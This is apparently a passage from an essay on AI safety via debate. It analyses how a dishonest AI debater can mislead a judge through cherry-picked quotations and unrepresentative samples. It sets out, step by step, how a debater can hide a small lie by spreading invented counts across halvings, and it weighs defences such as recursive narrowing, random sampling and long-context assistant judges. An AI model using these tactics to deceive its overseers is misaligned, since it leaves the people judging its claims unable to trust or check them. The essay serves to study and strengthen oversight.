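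A judge could also answer a specific question before giving a verdict, such as "Which quoted passage directly supports this claim, and has the other side added anything that changes its meaning?" Hu and colleagues tested something like the first half of this question. They built a monitor that checks whether any single post directly supports a claim, and gave its assessment to the model making the decision. This made all four models they tested more accurate. But the monitor looks for missing links between pieces of evidence, and a cherry-picked quotation may support its claim without any missing link. For example, "The deck carried the full test load without moving" directly supports the claim that the bridge is strong, so it would probably pass the check unless the judge also asked about January.

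## What if the relevant context is spread across the whole document?

In the load test example, one more passage corrects the false impression, and the judge only has to notice it. When a debater presents an unusual passage as typical, there may be no single passage that corrects the impression. The judge would need to know a fact about the whole document, but can't see the whole document.

Suppose a shop has 64 customer reviews of a kettle, 48 favourable and 16 unfavourable. Two AIs debate whether most reviewers liked the kettle, and the correct answer is yes. The judge knows that there are 64 reviews but hasn't read them. The dishonest debater quotes three unfavourable reviews, and the honest debater quotes three favourable ones. All six quotations are genuine and complete, and the surrounding text doesn't change their meaning. Having seen three of each, the judge has no reason to prefer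 either answer.

A fourth favourable review wouldn't help, because the dishonest debater can quote a fourth unfavourable one. It can keep matching them until it has used all 16, so the honest debater gets ahead only with its seventeenth. At two reviews per turn, that takes nine turns, far more than most of the debates about stories lasted. Even then, the 31 unseen reviews might all be unfavourable, so the judge would have to treat the opponent's failure to quote another as evidence that they aren't.

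Irving and colleagues noticed a similar problem in debates about simulations with random outcomes. One debater shows a plausible but unrepresentative outcome, and the other can reply with an equally plausible one that supports the opposite conclusion. The reply suggests that single outcomes can't settle the question. But a dishonest debater can use the same reply against a reasonable sample, as in the kettle example.

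### What a quotation can prove

A quotation proves that a document contains certain words, so it can show that somebody complained about the lid and refute the claim that nobody did. It can't by itself prove that such complaints are rare, that a particular complaint is atypical, or that no reviewer mentions a fire, because those claims are about all the text the judge hasn't seen.

The difference comes down to certificate size, the fewest passages that settle a question whatever the rest of the document contains. When a debater cuts off the words "provided lorries stay off it", the certificate is one passage. For the kettle, it depends heavily on the claim:

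| Claim about the 64 reviews | Fewest reviews that prove it, if true | Fewest that refute it, if false |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody mentions a fire | 1 | 64 |
| Nobody mentions a fire | 64 | 1 |
| Most are favourable | 33 | 32 |
| Exactly 48 are favourable | 64 | 17 |

Proving that most of the reviews are favourable takes 33 favourable reviews, or 52 percent of the collection, because the other 31 can't outnumber them. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges saw a much smaller share of each story and were still usually right. Either a small part of the story was enough to prove the answer, or the judges accepted much less than proof, so the experiment provides little evidence about questions like the one about the kettle.

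Sometimes one sentence in the document summarizes the relevant context. If the shop's page states that 48 of 64 customers recommend the kettle, the honest debater can quote that sentence, provided the judge trusts whoever wrote it.

Without a shortcut, the debaters can make general claims and leave each other to find counterexamples, as with the rusting bridge. But a single counterexample refutes only a claim about every item. If the dishonest debater claims that 40 of the 64 reviews are unfavourable, the honest debater has to quote 25 favourable ones to refute this. So even when debaters can make general claims, which they can't in feature debates, refuting one by quotation may take as much quotation as proving the opposite.

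### Questions that no list of passages settles

A majority at least has a certificate, however large. Questions about tone, character or the overall argument of a text may have none.

Two people who have read every word of a novel may disagree about whether its narrator is a snob, and if they do, even quoting the whole novel wouldn't settle it. When careful readers do agree, their agreement may depend on the order and proportions of the text, which excerpts don't preserve. A character's generosity in chapter 2 looks different after chapter 20 reveals the motive. An essayist may spend ten pages on the strongest case against a proposal and two on the reasons for supporting it anyway. A debater could fill every turn with accurate quotations from the ten pages. The opponent can quote the sentence where the essayist changes direction, but that sentence doesn't show the length of the concession,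 which is part of the evidence for how confident the essayist is.

The honest debater can still offer an interpretation of the document and challenge its opponent to explain the passages that best support that interpretation. The judge then compares how much of the text each interpretation accounts for. Literary critics argue in roughly this way, and it can be persuasive. But the debaters choose which passages the interpretations have to explain.

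### Narrowing a count to one review

In the kettle example, the honest debater can do much better than quote reviews. Irving and colleagues' method for counting prime numbers, which repeatedly halves the part in dispute, also works for reviews.

The dishonest debater first has to state a number, say 40 unfavourable reviews, and divide it between reviews 1–32 and reviews 33–64. The honest debater picks a half whose count is too high, and they repeat this until one review is left:

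| Reviews in dispute | Unfavourable reviews claimed | True number | Claims for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 40 | 16 | 22 and 18 |
| 33–64 | 18 | 6 | 10 and 8 |
| 33–48 | 10 | 4 | 5 and 5 |
| 41–48 | 5 | 1 | 3 and 2 |
| 45–48 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| 47–48 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 47 | 1 | 0 | |

After six halvings, the dishonest debater is committed to claiming that review 47 is unfavourable. The judge reads it and finds "Boils in no time, and it looks lovely". The judge has read one review and checked six additions, without having to trust any of the honest debater's claims.

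The judge could not inspect much less than this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if an answer can depend on any of *n* yes-or-no items, the judge must inspect at least log₂ *n* bits. That is six bits for 64 reviews and about 20 for a million. Letting the judge check at random hardly helps, since a judge who is wrong at most a third of the time still needs at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

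The honest debater can also defend its own count this way, but claiming an exact number is risky. If it claims exactly 48 favourable reviews and has misread one, its opponent can trace the mistake to that review and win, even though most customers did like the kettle. It would be safer to claim "at least 40" and leave out any review whose verdict is unclear. Since 33 are enough for a majority, the honest debater can leave out up to 15.

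### What the method requires

The honest debater must know the true counts, the judge must be able to assess each item alone, and the results must combine by a simple rule such as addition. The debaters also need to refer to parts of the collection in a way the judge understands. This is easy with numbered reviews, but harder with an author's irony, which is difficult to divide into parts.

Knowing the counts is no problem with 64 reviews. With a very large collection, the debaters may have only estimates, and Barnes and colleagues describe how a dishonest debater could exploit this. In their example, the debaters can count exactly within small intervals. For larger ones they have a rule of thumb that is right on average but makes errors. They also happen to know the exact total. The dishonest debater proceeds as follows:

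1. It claims a total that is too high by some number *k*.
2. It estimates the count for each half and works out how far the two estimates fall short of its claim. On average, they fall short by *k*.
3. It adds half the shortfall to each estimate and presents the results as exact counts.
4. The honest debater has only its own estimates, so it can't tell which half contains the mistake and has to guess.
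5. The dishonest debater does the same with the half that the honest debater picks.

The amount the dishonest debater has to hide halves each time. By the time the interval is small enough to count exactly, the claim about it will probably be true.

Suppose there are 65,536 reviews and the debaters can count exactly up to 64. The true number of unfavourable reviews is 32,764, just under half, but the dishonest debater claims 32,772, just over half. Halving the set of reviews ten times leaves one of 1,024 blocks of 64. If the eight invented complaints are in eight different blocks, an honest debater who guesses at every step has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching one of them.

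This works only because the lie is small compared with the collection. Suppose instead that a quarter of the 65,536 reviews are unfavourable, as with the kettle, and the dishonest debater claims that five eighths are. It then has to invent an average of 24 complaints in every block of 64. If it concentrates them in a few blocks, the honest debater's estimates will reveal a problem there. If it spreads them evenly, the honest debater will find some in whichever block it ends up. So estimates may be good enough when the majority is clear but dangerous when the vote is close. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate to deal with obfuscated arguments, and its stability assumption excludes close calls for much the same reason.

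The requirement that the judge can assess each item alone is more serious, because passages can change each other's meaning. If review 47 reads "Same as the person above, I'm afraid", the judge also has to see review 46. If review 3 mentions that one star is the best score on this website, a judge who sees only "One star!" in review 47 will misread it. The honest debater can deal with either case by quoting one more passage. The task is much harder if many passages affect many others, as they do in a novel or a long legal contract. Sixty-four passages form 2,016 pairs, and 1,024 of those pairs have one passage in each half of the document. A debate that narrows to one half therefore excludes most of the pairs at the first step.

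The third requirement fails when counting is the wrong way to reach the answer. Suppose three of the 16 unfavourable reviewers report that the kettle caught fire, and the question is whether the shop should keep selling it. Both debaters may agree on every count and still disagree about how many satisfied customers it takes to outweigh a fire. Irving and colleagues think that narrowing the dispute works perfectly when considerations combine by something like addition, but they don't know whether it works in general.

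### Summaries and random samples

They came to that conclusion about a more flexible version of the same idea. One debater summarises all the evidence, the other can challenge any part of it, and the debate then narrows to that part. For the kettle, the honest debater might write that 48 of 64 reviewers liked it, mostly because it boils quickly, and that the lid caused most of the complaints. If the opponent disputes the first number, they can settle it by halving, and the judge can provisionally accept whatever the opponent doesn't challenge.

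A summary can still mislead when every statement in it is true. If it has one sentence about the 48 satisfied customers and nine about the 16 dissatisfied ones, the opponent has no error to point to. The opponent can object to the balance or write its own summary, but then the judge has to choose between two accurate summaries with different emphases.

Random sampling deals with balance more directly. If software draws nine of the 64 reviews at random, most of the nine will be favourable about 96 percent of the time. This requires much less quotation than presenting 33 reviews, and neither debater can influence the draw as long as the rules don't let them request another. The judge also sees what an ordinary review looks like, which a debater's own selection can't show.

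However, a random sample will usually miss a rare passage that decides the question. If a report of 2,000 sentences contains one retraction, nine random sentences will include it less than half a percent of the time. A debater who knows where the retraction is can quote it in one turn. It would therefore make sense to use random samples for questions of proportion and leave the debaters to find the single passages that matter.

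Sampling can also check a claim that a debater has already made. Suppose the dishonest debater has to list the 40 reviews it counts as unfavourable. At least 24 of them must really be favourable, so checking one at random has at least a 60 percent chance of exposing a false label, and checking five has a more than 99 percent chance.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* relies on the same kind of random check, which becomes less effective as the majority shrinks. It is even less effective for claims that every item has some property. If the debater claims that all 64 reviews are favourable when one isn't, a random check has only a one in 64 chance of finding the exception. But an opponent who has read the reviews can quote it.

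### A judge or assistant that reads everything

The simplest solution might be to stop hiding the document from the judge. A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists several models with windows of about a million tokens, enough to fit *War and Peace*, which takes about 753,000. A developer could use such a model as the judge, or give a human judge an assistant that has read the whole document.

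Whether this works depends on how reliably the model uses what it has read. Models are now very good at finding particular facts in long texts. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, a standard long-context test made up largely of such searches, as mostly saturated for leading models. It doesn't consider OOLONG-synth, which requires models to gather information from many parts of a text, to be saturated. *LongBench Pro* (2026) similarly separates questions that need only one continuous stretch of text from those where missing any segment spoils the answer. This is close to the difference between local and spread context in a debate.

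In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built OOLONG-synth from thousands of short items that are easy to classify, such as messages as spam or not and reviews as positive or negative. They asked questions such as which category was most common and whether the proportions changed after a certain date. They also used transcripts of people playing Dungeons & Dragons, with questions about dice rolls and spells across up to 24 episodes. Most models scored below 50 percent when given about 128,000 tokens of text.

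The models mostly failed at finding and counting the right items, not at understanding each one. When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to every item, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. Some models also left many questions unanswered. With 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 percent of the questions, often describing the task as impossible, and Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 45 percent. Declining to answer is at least safer than miscounting for a model that assists a judge.

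*Beyond Facts* (Guo, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) has the closest test to the kettle example. It gave models 50 viewers' comments on a new film or song and asked whether most viewers were positive, which aspect they discussed most, and what percentage fell into each category. On the simplest questions about the most common category, GPT-5.1 was right 86 percent of the time. Its percentage estimates for those categories put about 7 percent of the comments in the wrong place. It did worse on finer questions, correctly naming the second most common combination of topic and attitude only 56 percent of the time. Models generally did better when one category had a clear lead, as the favourable reviews of the kettle do.

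Guo and colleagues also removed the comments and left only facts such as the title, cast and plot. The models still did better than chance, so an assistant's account of what people wrote may partly reflect its prediction of what they would write. A debater could exploit that by choosing quotations that match the prediction.

Other results support this. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but their performance fell sharply as the tasks became harder. On *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests understanding of whole online discussion threads, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 60.0 percent, or 66.7 percent when it reasoned step by step. All these models are older than the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, which may well make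 fewer mistakes.

How a model reads also matters. A program could show a model the kettle reviews one at a time, record each verdict and add them up. Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that this would solve much of OOLONG-synth, since its items are independent. It wouldn't work so well for the game transcripts, where players discuss an event over many turns and sometimes revise it later. Searching can also easily miss some examples when there are many. When the researchers let GPT-5 search those transcripts for relevant lines instead of reading them in full, its score fell by 16 to 18 points.

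Careful note-taking seems more promising than searching. Belcak and colleagues had models read selectively and repeatedly condense what they had read, so that they never held much text at once. Accuracy on long inputs fell little or not at all. In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, a much smaller model trained to manage its own reading scored below GPT-5.4 on shorter OOLONG-synth documents but matched it on those over 40,000 tokens.

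The judge would still have to decide how far to trust the assistant. If it is a copy of the debaters' model, it may share their blind spots, and if it has bad intentions of its own, its summary could be cherry-picked too, and more effectively than any debater's quotation. But the judge can treat the assistant's report as one more claim in the debate, made by a participant with no assigned side. If it reports 45 favourable reviews, either debater can challenge the number and narrow the dispute to a single review.

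### When reading is not enough

If a judge has read the whole document but can't understand it, a debater can still mislead them about what it means, though no longer about what it contains.

Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One debater claims that the first mistake is a lemma on page 1729. The other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. Access to the full proof doesn't help the judge, who doesn't know what most of the words mean.

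The debaters may still be able to narrow the dispute to a step that the judge can check by its logical form. In Irving and colleagues' example, both sides agree that one object is the "left adjoint" of another, that the other object is unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of left adjoints can see that the first object must be unique too. Once a debater has committed to where the first mistake is, it can't avoid this conclusion by rejecting an earlier statement. Irving and colleagues are unsure whether people can make these checks reliably, and whether someone could slip in a step that looks logical but isn't. They also worry about debates of a hundred statements in which the judge can follow only about three at a time.

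Many subjects don't allow even this much. Suppose the 64 reviews are chemists' assessments of a catalyst, again with 48 favourable. The judge has read all of them, so the dishonest debater can't hide the favourable ones. But one chemist has written that the reaction rate "levels off above 400 kelvin", and the judge can't tell whether this is praise, a complaint or neither. If the debaters halve the count until only that review is left, the judge will have the full text of the one disputed review and still won't know who is right. More quotation won't help, because the judge has already read all the text. The honest debater has to explain the chemistry, but the dishonest debater can offer an explanation too, and no software can verify it.
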